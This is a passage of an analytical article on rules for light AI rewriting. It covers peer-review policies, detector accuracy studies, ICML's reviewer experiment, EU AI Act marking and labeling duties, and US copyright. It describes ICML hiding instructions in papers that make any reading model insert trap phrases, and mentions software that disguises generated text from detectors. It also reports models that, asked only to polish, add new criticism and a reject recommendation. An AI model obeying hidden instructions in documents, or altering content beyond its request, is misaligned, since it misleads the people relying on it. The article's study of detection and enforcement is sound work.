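| ICML 2026 "conservative", reviews | Incidental use in tools such as spelling and grammar checkers | All other use |

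These rules differ on paraphrase. If the library complaint were a peer review, EMNLP would allow the paraphrased version, since its rule explicitly allows paraphrasing. Wikipedia's rule would probably forbid a comparable edit to an article. ICML's word "polish" could be read either way.

Even ICML's conservative rule exempts spelling and grammar checkers, which now often contain language models. The exemption covers "inadvertent use" in tools that did not traditionally rely on such models. A reviewer may therefore accept a correction from a word processor but may not ask a chatbot for the same correction, and no detector could enforce this distinction.

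### Fifty thousand reviews

Saha and colleagues tested whether detectors could enforce a rule that allows only polishing. They started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, which people must have written without modern AI. They then had models produce reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input:

- a review generated from the paper and the conference's guidelines;
- a review generated from the same material plus published advice on good reviewing;
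- a review expanded from the key points of a human review, with the paper attached;
- a polished version of a human review.

For the expanded reviews, a model condensed each human review into a list of key points averaging 163 words, and a model then turned the list into a review averaging 679 words. For the polished reviews, the researchers gave a model only the human review and instructed it to improve or paraphrase the wording while keeping the meaning and technical content. They discarded any polished review more than 1.25 times as long as its original.

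In the harder part of the test, five models wrote the reviews from varied prompts. The table shows the share of reviews that each detector classified as AI. For Pangram 3.0 and GPTZero, the label "Mixed" counts as human, which gives reviewers the benefit of the doubt.

| Review | Pangram 3.0 | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, untouched | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Human, polished | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
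| Expanded from key points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| Generated, with reviewing advice | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |
| Generated, guidelines only | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |

The commercial detectors separate polished reviews from generated ones far better here than Karr and colleagues' results for rewritten abstracts would suggest. Saha and colleagues gave the model stricter instructions, removed versions that had grown too long, and counted only the strongest label. The results also depend on the polishing model. Pangram labeled 0.5 percent of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI" but 5.5 percent of those polished by Qwen-3-30B. GPTZero's figures were 1.3 and 9.2 percent.

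The "Mixed" label doesn't identify polishing consistently. Pangram classified 74.7 percent of the polished reviews as human and about 22 percent as mixed, while GPTZero classified only 10.5 percent as human and about 86 percent as mixed. A conference that banned all AI use and treated "Mixed" as a violation would miss about three-quarters of the polished reviews with Pangram and about a tenth with GPTZero. GPTZero would also mislabel some untouched reviews.

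Saha and colleagues also used Pangram to score other kinds of polishing. When they accepted every Grammarly suggestion on 100 human reviews, Pangram labeled 89 "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". They also translated human reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back into English, to imitate reviewers who supply every point themselves but write in another language first. Pangram labeled at least about 1 percent of these "AI".

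### What counts as enforceable

NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. Saha and colleagues calculate that a false-positive rate of 3 percent would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That figure holds only if every review is a polished human draft, because Pangram flagged none of the unpolished human drafts.

More realistically, suppose half of the 75,000 reviews are polished, 20 percent are generated, and people wrote the rest unaided. At Pangram's rates, about 14,700 generated reviews and 1,160 polished ones would be labeled "AI", so about 7 percent of those labels would be wrong. If only 2 percent of reviews are generated and half are still polished, about 1,160 labels would again be wrong, but they would make up 44 percent of the "AI" labels.

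If a conference has to be 90 percent sure before it accuses anyone, the label alone is enough in the first case but not in the second. So whether a conference can enforce the rule depends partly on how many people break it. Saha and colleagues focus on the number of innocent people accused, which stays above a thousand in both cases. That is a good reason not to punish anyone on a label alone, but a conference could still use the label to choose which reviews to examine.

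Their title is therefore too broad if "enforceable" includes investigation by people, but it is justified for automatic enforcement, where a penalty follows directly from the detector's output.

In this study, Pangram still labeled about 93 percent of the generated reviews "AI" or "Mixed" after they were run once through Undetectable AI, a program that disguises generated text, although the same program had evaded a later version of Pangram in Karr and colleagues' test. A conference that counted "Mixed" as a violation in order to catch disguised reviews would also accuse about a quarter of the reviewers who only polished their own reviews.

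### When a polish adds new criticism

A reviewer can ask a model to polish a review and get back an argument that was not in the draft. Saha and colleagues identified three features of a request that made this more likely: attaching the paper under review, leaving out an instruction to preserve the content, and setting a word limit above the draft's length. Models tended to write up to such a limit.

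The researchers compared four polishing strategies. The loosest had all three features, and each stricter strategy removed one more. They then used another model, Gemini, to judge whether each polished review contained technical information missing from the original. Across the strategies, the share of reviews with new content correlated highly with the share that Pangram labeled "AI". To check Gemini's results, two of the researchers read 50 pairs of reviews, and the results matched their final verdicts in 88 percent of cases.

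In one example, a reviewer had praised the presentation of an idea and asked how the training data were divided into batches. The model's polished version, written without an instruction to preserve content, contained a recommendation to reject the paper, a request for more ablation studies, which test a system with parts removed, and a description of one design choice as "somewhat arbitrary". None of this appears in the part of the draft that Saha and colleagues print. A reviewer who submitted this version unread would have broken the rule without intending to, and the paper's authors would have had to answer criticism that the reviewer had not made.

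The limit of 1.25 times the original length rules out some of these cases, but it is a weak check on content. If a model cuts 50 words from a 400-word review and adds 150 words of new criticism, the review still passes. It also passes if the model replaces one reason with another.

Saha and colleagues manually confirmed that the polished reviews wrongly labeled "AI" contained no new technical content. But polishing can still change the reason a reviewer gives for a recommendation. In one of their examples, the reviewer called a paper's results "quite surprising" and recommended acceptance. In the polished version, the reason for acceptance is "the novelty of the findings". A result can be surprising without being new, and conferences ask reviewers to judge novelty. The edit may have preserved the reviewer's meaning, but only the reviewer can confirm that.

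### How many reviews are really AI-written

Pangram Labs announced in 2025 that 21 percent of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues argue that this figure probably includes reviews that people partly wrote. Their test results can be used to estimate how much this affects the figure.

Let $g$ be the share of reviews that a model generated in full, and let $f$ be the share of all other reviews that Pangram labels "AI". Pangram caught 98.3 percent of the generated reviews in the harder part of the test. If that rate holds at ICLR, then

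$$0.21 = 0.983\,g + f(1-g), \qquad g = \frac{0.21 - f}{0.983 - f}$$

If every other review was a carefully polished human draft, $f$ is 0.031 and $g$ is about 19 percent. Careful polishing alone would therefore barely affect the estimate.

Other kinds of help matter much more. Pangram labeled around 20 percent of reviews "AI" when the reviewer meant only to polish but used a looser request. For reviews expanded from key points, the rate was more than 90 percent. If one in nine of the other reviews were expanded this way, $f$ would be about 0.1 and $g$ only about 12 percent. If all the other reviews were polished with a looser request, $g$ would fall to about 1 percent, though this is an extreme assumption.

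Expanded reviews express human judgments in mostly machine wording, so "fully AI-generated" misdescribes them. They still break a rule that allows only polishing, and Saha and colleagues count them as violations when scoring detectors. The 21 percent could therefore overstate how many reviewers gave the whole task to a model and still be a fair estimate of how many broke such a rule.

### What reviewers did under each rule

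ICML's experiment shows how people behave under a rule of this kind. Kim and colleagues took some of the reviewers who would accept either rule and randomly assigned them to one of the two. They then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, which classed 48.2 percent as human-written under the ban and 35.4 percent under the permissive rule. The ban reduced AI use but did not come close to eliminating it.

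In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model. The true share is probably higher. Pangram found signs of AI in about half of the reviews under the ban, and Saha and colleagues' test suggests that Pangram misses most polishing. Grammar checkers, which the ban allowed, may account for some of the difference between the survey's figure and Pangram's. Only a small share of ICML's reviewers took the survey, and ICML had excluded those it had already caught.

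Under the permissive rule, 36.5 percent of respondents reported at least one use that the rule explicitly forbade. About 24 percent had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 16 percent to draft an outline or parts of the review. Many others used models in ways that the rule didn't mention. Nearly 23 percent had a model expand notes into full text, which Pangram almost always labels "AI", and about 41 percent used one to check technical correctness.

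Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or said they did not know where the boundary was. Concrete examples in the rules could help reviewers who are unsure of the boundary, but would do little for those with too many papers to read. A rule could state, for instance, that a model may correct a paragraph of criticism but may not expand the note "weak baselines" into a paragraph.

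Which rule a paper was reviewed under had almost no effect on whether it was accepted. ICML accepted 27.0 percent of the papers that Kim and colleagues randomly moved to the ban and 26.5 percent of those that stayed under the permissive rule. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 5.5 to 7 percent longer. These are the effects of being assigned to a rule that many people broke, so they don't show what would happen if everyone complied.

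ICML enforced its ban with hidden instructions instead of a style detector. The instructions, placed in each paper under the ban, told any model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its answer. The conference chose the phrases at random from about 170,000, looked for them in the reviews, and had people verify every match. ICML estimated the chance of even one false match among roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. It rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers it caught this way.

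These phrases are far stronger evidence than a detector's score, but they show only that someone gave the paper to a model. The trap would miss a reviewer who pasted only a finished review into a chatbot for polishing, which the ban also covered. Under the permissive rule, reviewers could upload the paper, so the phrases could not prove a violation. The trap also works only on people who copy the model's output without noticing the odd phrases, and several survey respondents called it "already obsolete".

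### Whether an imperfect rule is worth having

The main argument for these rules is that many people obey them without being caught or threatened. Among the ICML reviewers who explained why they had not used a model, 61.7 percent mentioned the policy. Honest people also don't have to guess what is allowed when there is a rule. For example, a Wikipedia editor who reads the exception learns that correcting grammar is fine and that the meaning needs checking afterwards.

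One group of survey respondents objected that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". The claim about honest reviewers is partly true when a detector is used, because a reviewer who polishes within the rules is more likely to be falsely accused than one who avoids AI altogether. But "doing nothing" is too strong, since Pangram correctly labeled almost all the undisguised generated reviews.

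Other respondents preferred a complete ban because they expected any permitted use to expand gradually. The survey gives this view some support, since many reviewers went beyond polishing under the permissive rule. But more than a fifth of those under the ban admitted breaking it. A complete ban would also take away help that most respondents considered acceptable, including help for people who write in a second language.

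These objections apply mainly to punishing people on a detector's output. An institution can keep the rule and rely on other evidence.

Disclosure is the easiest alternative to introduce. ICMJE asks authors to report AI writing assistance instead of limiting it to copyediting, and Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which reviewers describe how they used a model. A reviewer who declares that a model polished their review has already explained a "Mixed" label, but someone who generated the whole review can make the same declaration. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which more than half of employees reported hiding their AI use and presenting its output as their own. A form would therefore be more useful for learning about common practices than for catching violations, and it would work only if honest answers carried no penalty.

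A reviewer who keeps the original draft can show it after a false accusation. Suppose the conference in the earlier example asks everyone whose review is labeled "AI" for a draft, and 90 percent of the 1,160 people who had only polished can provide one. About 116 still could not clear themselves this way. The conference would have to tell reviewers in advance to save their drafts, and it should not treat a missing draft as proof that a review was generated.

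A draft also lets a committee apply the rule against adding content as written, by checking the finished review for criticisms that are missing from the draft. On Wikipedia, an editor could save the unpolished text first and add the model's copyedits as a separate change, so that the page history would show exactly what the model altered. In both cases, the original draft could still have come from another chatbot.

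Some ICML respondents proposed that conferences provide their own model and log its use. The logs would show whether a reviewer submitted a complete review for correction or asked for a list of weaknesses. However, nobody could stop a reviewer from using a different model, and the logs would contain confidential opinions about unpublished work.

The remaining option is to judge a review's content and ignore its origin. ICML already holds reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, and it can discipline them for invented content whether or not they used a model. According to Saha and colleagues, conferences typically act only on verifiable evidence, such as a citation of a nonexistent paper. An accused reviewer can contest that evidence, but nobody can inspect why a commercial detector labeled a review "AI".

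But judging content takes expertise, and people can mistake fluency or length for quality. At ICML, the researchers who supervised reviewers tended to rate longer reviews higher. An earlier experiment, which Kim and colleagues cite, found that padding reviews without adding useful information raised their ratings. A generated review with no obvious errors could easily pass a check of its content.

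Sometimes the origin of a text matters as well as its content. Some ICML respondents objected to AI reviews regardless of quality because they believed authors deserve the judgment of a peer who has read the paper. Writing teachers care about origin too. In both cases, checking the content can support a rule against generation but cannot replace it.

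## Where the law draws the line

Two laws bear directly on light rewriting. Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, whether a text needs an AI mark depends on how it was produced, while in the United States, who holds copyright in it depends on whose expression it contains. A paraphrase can therefore count as AI output under the EU law and as a person's work under the US one.

### The duty to mark AI output

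Article 50 requires the providers of generative AI systems, such as the company behind a chatbot, to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read and to offer a way to detect the mark. The mark can be invisible to readers. The duty covers text, images, audio and video. It also covers content that mixes human and AI material, so starting from a human draft does not in itself exempt the result.

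Two exceptions matter for light rewriting. A provider need not mark output when the system only assists with standard editing, or when it does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how to apply these exceptions in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, issued on July 20, 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

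The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for example with small edits to grammar and readability, without generating anything new. An edit goes beyond this if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The Commission uses the same criterion to help decide whether an alteration is substantial, which it says must be assessed case by case.

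In the Commission's examples, grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation need no mark. Summaries need one, as does paraphrasing or rewriting that "changes style, structure and meaning" beyond grammar and minor points of style.

The draft guidelines that the Commission circulated in May exempted grammar correction and spellchecking but listed translations and summaries as changes that require a mark. The final version, in July, moved translation to the exempt list and added minor polishing to it. It also added paraphrasing to the changes that require a mark, which made the distinction between a light polish and a paraphrase explicit for the first time.

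Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to meet the marking duty, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### The library complaint under the European test

Length aside, the library complaint with corrected spelling clearly needs no mark. The light polish should not need one either, because replacing "anyway" with "regardless" is a very minor change of style. The full rewrite does need one, because the model dropped the resident's "I" and added a claim about councils in general.

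The paraphrase is harder to classify. If "style, structure and meaning" requires a change in all three, it needs no mark, because it makes the same points in the same order and number of sentences, and its meaning shifts only slightly, from "claim" to "rely on". If a material change in any one is enough, it probably needs a mark because of its style. The original's "Somebody should of added that up first" sounds like an annoyed resident, while the paraphrase's "Someone ought to have checked this beforehand" could come from an auditor.

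The second reading has more support. The Commission's general criterion is "meaning, style or intent", and an example should not be narrower than the criterion it illustrates. The Act's wording also supports this reading, because it exempts a system only if the system does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Replacing 28 of 40 words seems to substantially alter the input, even if the meaning stays the same.

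Translation is the best argument for the first reading. A translation replaces nearly every word and often rearranges the sentences, yet it needs no mark, so replacing words can't by itself make a change substantial. If translation is exempt because it preserves meaning, it seems a faithful paraphrase should be exempt too. A resident could have a model translate the complaint into French and back. Both steps would be exempt, and the result would be close to a paraphrase.

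One possible answer is that a good translation is supposed to preserve the writer's style, while a paraphrase isn't. But the guidelines don't give a reason for exempting translation, and a court might not accept this one. Until a court decides, a cautious provider would mark the paraphrase.

If a change of style is enough, the duty could also cover much of what users call polishing, because the style changes that van Nuenen measured would be hard to call minor. A provider may therefore have to mark the text it returns when a user asks for "a quick polish".

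Very small edits can also require a mark. Deleting "don't" from the resident's first sentence would require one because it reverses the meaning. But the provider's software would have to detect the reversal, and the model that made the edit has already failed to avoid it.

### How one chatbot can sort its output

The same chatbot may correct one user's spelling and write another user's essay. The European Commission says that the marking duty does not apply to content to which such a system makes only minor changes. The provider's software therefore has to decide whether to mark each answer, based on what the guidelines call a case-specific assessment.

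Comparing the answer with the draft would work better than sorting by the wording of the request, and a provider has both texts whenever a user pastes in a draft. Sorting by wording would be simple but unreliable, since models often edit more than users ask.

Suppose the provider marks every answer with an edit ratio above 0.3. This rule would mark the paraphrase, at 0.70, but not the light polish of the complaint, at 0.20. It would also mark translations, which are exempt, and miss the deleted "don't", so the provider would need to recognize translations separately and check for changes in meaning. The guidelines suggest no numerical limit, so two providers could reasonably choose different limits.

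A watermark in text is usually a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, which the system creates as it writes, before there is a finished answer to compare with the draft. The guidelines also allow providers to add marks after generation, so a system could measure the change first and then mark the answer if necessary. Lightly edited text leaves little room for a statistical pattern in any case, because a model that is copying most of a draft has few words to choose.

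A provider could avoid the problem by marking everything. The exceptions remove a duty to mark but do not appear to forbid marking, and the threat of a fine gives companies more reason to worry about missing marks than unnecessary ones. However, the Commission expects marking to reliably distinguish AI-generated or manipulated content from other content. A mark on a spell-checked letter would mislead readers into thinking that a model had changed it substantially.

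Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission announced on June 10 in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The law firm Freshfields describes the final version in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Providers that follow the code must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens but need not watermark shorter text. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), free-form text cannot carry metadata, the information stored with a file.

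The library complaint is about 50 tokens long, so a provider that follows the code could leave every version of it unmarked, including the full rewrite. The concession is sensible because a statistical pattern is hard to detect in so few words, but it means the rule on paraphrases will matter mainly for essays, articles and long emails.

Even if a text carries a mark, a teacher may not be able to check for it. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists because it is one of the less reliable methods. A missing mark would also prove little, because the text might be short or exempt, predate the deadline, or come from a provider that ignored the law.

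A mark would show that a text had probably passed through a particular company's system, but not whose argument the text contains. The European Commission states that the marking duty concerns how content came to exist, not who created it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A school that wants to know who wrote an essay therefore can't use the mark in place of a draft.

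### When readers have to be told

Article 50 places a separate duty on deployers, meaning people and organizations that use AI systems professionally. When they publish text to inform the public about matters of public interest, they must tell readers if AI generated or manipulated it. Unlike the mark, this disclosure must be clear to readers without a special tool.

A resident who emails the complaint to the council has not published it. If the resident posts it on a public website, it is published text about public services, but the resident still does not have to label it because the Act does not cover personal use. If a local newspaper has a chatbot paraphrase the complaint before printing it, the newspaper is a deployer and must label the text unless it qualifies for an exemption.

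The newspaper qualifies only if someone reviews the text or exercises editorial control over it, and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must examine the substance, including at least checking the facts. An editor who contacts the council about the heating and asks how anyone knows that the two employees are on benefits would be reviewing the text. The European Commission says that superficial or purely formal checks do not count, so correcting only the spelling would not be enough.

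Under the guidelines, any substantive AI intervention after the review voids the exemption. If an editor approves an article and a colleague then has a chatbot paraphrase it, the new version would need another review. A late spelling correction should be harmless. The rule is a good one because a model can add claims that the editor never saw.

The guidelines give an AI-supported translation of a human-written article as an example of text that needs no label because someone has reviewed it. This suggests that an unreviewed translation would need a label, even though the provider did not have to mark it. The exception for standard editing applies to the marking duty and may not excuse publishers from labeling.

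Control and responsibility, two of the tests of authorship, determine whether readers see a label, but they don't affect the provider's duty to mark the text. A newspaper could publish an article that a chatbot wrote in full, with an invisible mark and no visible label, as long as an editor had checked it properly. A blogger who earns a regular income from writing about public health would owe readers a label if they published a chatbot's paraphrase of their own draft without reading it, even though they contributed far more to the text than the newspaper did.

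This result makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers about text that nobody has checked, but much less sense if readers want to know who wrote the text. According to Freshfields, publishers that follow the code must document their review arrangements and identify who holds editorial responsibility, but they don't have to record each review. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether anyone checked a particular article.

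The first draft of the code, from December 2025, would have given readers more detail by requiring deployers to classify deepfakes and published text as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". The final version dropped this requirement. It still offers separate icons for fully AI-generated and AI-modified content, along with a basic icon, but deployers can use a different icon or a plain label that meets the code's design rules.

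The taxonomy would have helped readers tell a paraphrased article from a generated one, which they can't do from a single label for all AI involvement. But publishers would have had to decide where assistance ends, and the evidence on detectors suggests that nobody could have checked their decisions from the text alone. Making the distinction optional lets careful publishers provide this information without forcing others to guess.

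The labeling duty began on August 2 with no grace period. It also applies to text that a model produced or changed before that date if the publisher releases it afterwards.

### Human expression in US copyright

Copyright protects the way a person expresses something, not the underlying ideas or facts. It requires only a little creativity, so the resident's original draft would probably qualify despite its length and spelling. A model's paraphrase raises a different question, because the resident wrote only some of the expression in it.

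The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies these principles to AI. The Office published this part of its report that January, after receiving more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright. It concluded that existing law is adequate and that each work needs its own assessment. Its view matters because it is the federal agency that decides whether to register a work, but courts have the final say.

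The U.S. Copyright Office distinguishes using AI to assist human creativity from using it to replace that creativity. Assistance does not affect copyright in the result. The distinction depends on how a person uses a system, so the same chatbot can assist one user and replace the creativity of another. Correcting the resident's spelling is plainly assistance. A light polish should be too, since few of the expressive choices come from the model.

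At the other extreme, a person who only gives instructions is not the author of what the model produces. The Office reasons that a prompt conveys ideas, while the system determines how to express them. Revising the prompt many times does not make the person an author, because each attempt is like rolling the dice again. Choosing the best answer does not either, because the Office regards this as accepting the system's expression rather than creating one's own. The Office limits this conclusion to current technology and accepts that future systems might give users enough control to count as authors.

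A draft is more than an instruction because it contains expression. Under the Copyright Office's rule, people who put their own copyrightable work into an AI system count as authors of whatever part of it remains perceptible in the output. The Office's main example is a drawing of a masked face with roses, which an artist gave to an image generator along with a request for a photorealistic picture. The outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems remained visible in the result. The Office registered the picture in 2023, but only for the human contribution that was clearly perceptible and separable from the rest.

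The Office refused to register a second picture, *Suryast*. The applicant had asked an AI program to apply the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph. The Office found that the applicant had too little control over the result and that, unlike the drawing, the photograph was not clearly visible in it. So supplying a human original is not enough for registration if too little of it survives.

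The Office compares the protection for such mixed works to that for derivative works, which are new works based on existing ones. A person who translates a novel can hold copyright in the translation's new expression, but not in the story, which remains the novelist's. When a model rewrites a text, the original writer likewise keeps copyright in the expression that carries over, but nobody holds copyright in the expression the model adds. The writer may also have a claim to the creative selection and arrangement of the human and AI material.

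### A paraphrased draft in the United States

The Office gives no example of paraphrased prose, so applying the rule to a paraphrase takes some judgment. The original draft is the easiest part, since the resident's rights in it do not change when the model paraphrases it. Making a new version of a work does not affect the copyright in the old one.

The paraphrase keeps 12 of the resident's 40 words, most of them words like "the" and "our". Copyright also protects more than exact wording, since otherwise anyone could copy a book by replacing its words with synonyms. The resident's choice of points and their order are still recognizable. But the heating and the employees are facts, the doubt about savings is an idea, and putting a few such points in a natural order takes little creativity, so the resident's protection in the paraphrase would be thin at best.

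Copyright would protect a longer and more personal text much more strongly. Suppose the resident writes a 1,000-word memoir about learning to read in the library, with scenes, remembered conversations and a structure that moves back and forth in time, and a model paraphrases it sentence by sentence. Few of the original phrases may survive, but the scenes, the selected details and their arrangement are recognizably the resident's expression. A magazine that printed the paraphrase without permission would be copying those elements, and the resident would have a good argument for copyright infringement.

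The magazine would be in a stronger position if it borrowed only a striking phrase that the model had added, because under the Office's approach no one owns that phrase. The resident would need to know which phrases came from the model, which is another reason to keep the original draft.

A full rewrite could leave even a memoir with little protection. If the model turned it into a general article about the value of public libraries, only the writer's ideas and facts might remain. The writer could then gain some protection by revising the article creatively, but not simply by approving it.

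The two contributions are also harder to separate in text than in the drawing. A viewer can point to the outline of a mask, but in a paraphrase the person and the model have both contributed to every sentence. *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence*, by the nonprofit Authors Alliance, asks how courts will identify the unprotected parts of what looks like a single unified work, and notes that existing methods for filtering out unprotected material may not work well for AI output.

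It is also hard to prove what a person contributed. Someone who gives a chatbot three facts and asks for a complaint has supplied ideas, while someone who gives it their own draft has supplied expression, yet the two letters could be almost identical. Authors Alliance points out that copyright registration has required very little information about the human's role and no documentation of it, so writers have had little guidance on what evidence would help them in a dispute.

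### Thaler and Allen

In the best-known US case on AI authorship, Stephen Thaler sought to register an image that Thaler said a machine had created autonomously. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that AI cannot be the author of a work with no human contribution, as Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* explains. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on March 2, 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The case has little to do with light rewriting. It rules out naming the model as the author of a paraphrased draft, but leaves open how much the person can claim.

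*Allen v. Perlmutter* could help clarify where the law draws the line. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts in the image generator Midjourney, then some editing in Photoshop, to make a picture that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and Allen sued in 2024. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on January 16, the government also asked for judgment without a trial. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026), the government argues that applicants must limit their claims to their own original contributions.

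The law firm McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on July 7, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and no decision appears to have been reported since.

Allen's case is about prompts, so neither outcome would directly settle the copyright status of a paraphrased draft. If Allen wins because detailed direction can amount to authorship, a writer who supplies a whole draft and directs its revision should have a stronger claim than Allen's. If Allen loses, the writer can still rely on the expression that survives from the draft, which the Copyright Office already accepts as a basis for protection.

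### The same paraphrase under both laws

The table applies the two tests to versions of the resident's memoir, which is long enough to need a watermark under the European code. The answers follow the Commission's guidelines and the Copyright Office's report, neither of which binds a court.

| What the model did | AI mark in the EU | Copyright in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the spelling | No | The resident's |
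| Polished it lightly | No, if meaning and style stay the same | The resident's |
| Translated it | No | The resident's for the expression that carries over, nobody's for the model's wording |
| Paraphrased it | Probably | The resident's for the expression that carries over, nobody's for the model's wording |
| Rewrote it fully | Yes | The resident's for whatever expression is still perceptible, which may be very little |
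| Wrote a memoir from a short request | Yes | Nobody's, unless a person adds to it or arranges it creatively |

A chatbot provider would therefore probably have to mark the paraphrased memoir in Europe, but the resident could still claim copyright in it in the United States. The mark would reflect the model's changes to the style, while the copyright would cover the scenes and details that the resident created and the model kept. Neither is evidence against the other, so a magazine that copied the memoir could not defend itself by pointing to the mark. The European Commission similarly says that, under EU law, labeling a deepfake does not affect whether copyright protects it.

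Translation and paraphrase are treated the same in the US column but probably not in the European one. For copyright, both are new wordings of expression that someone else created. The European guidelines distinguish between them without explaining why.

If an editor carefully checks a generated article and takes responsibility for it, a newspaper in Europe can publish it without a visible label. The same check would not make the editor the article's author under US copyright law, because the editor approved the sentences but did not write them.
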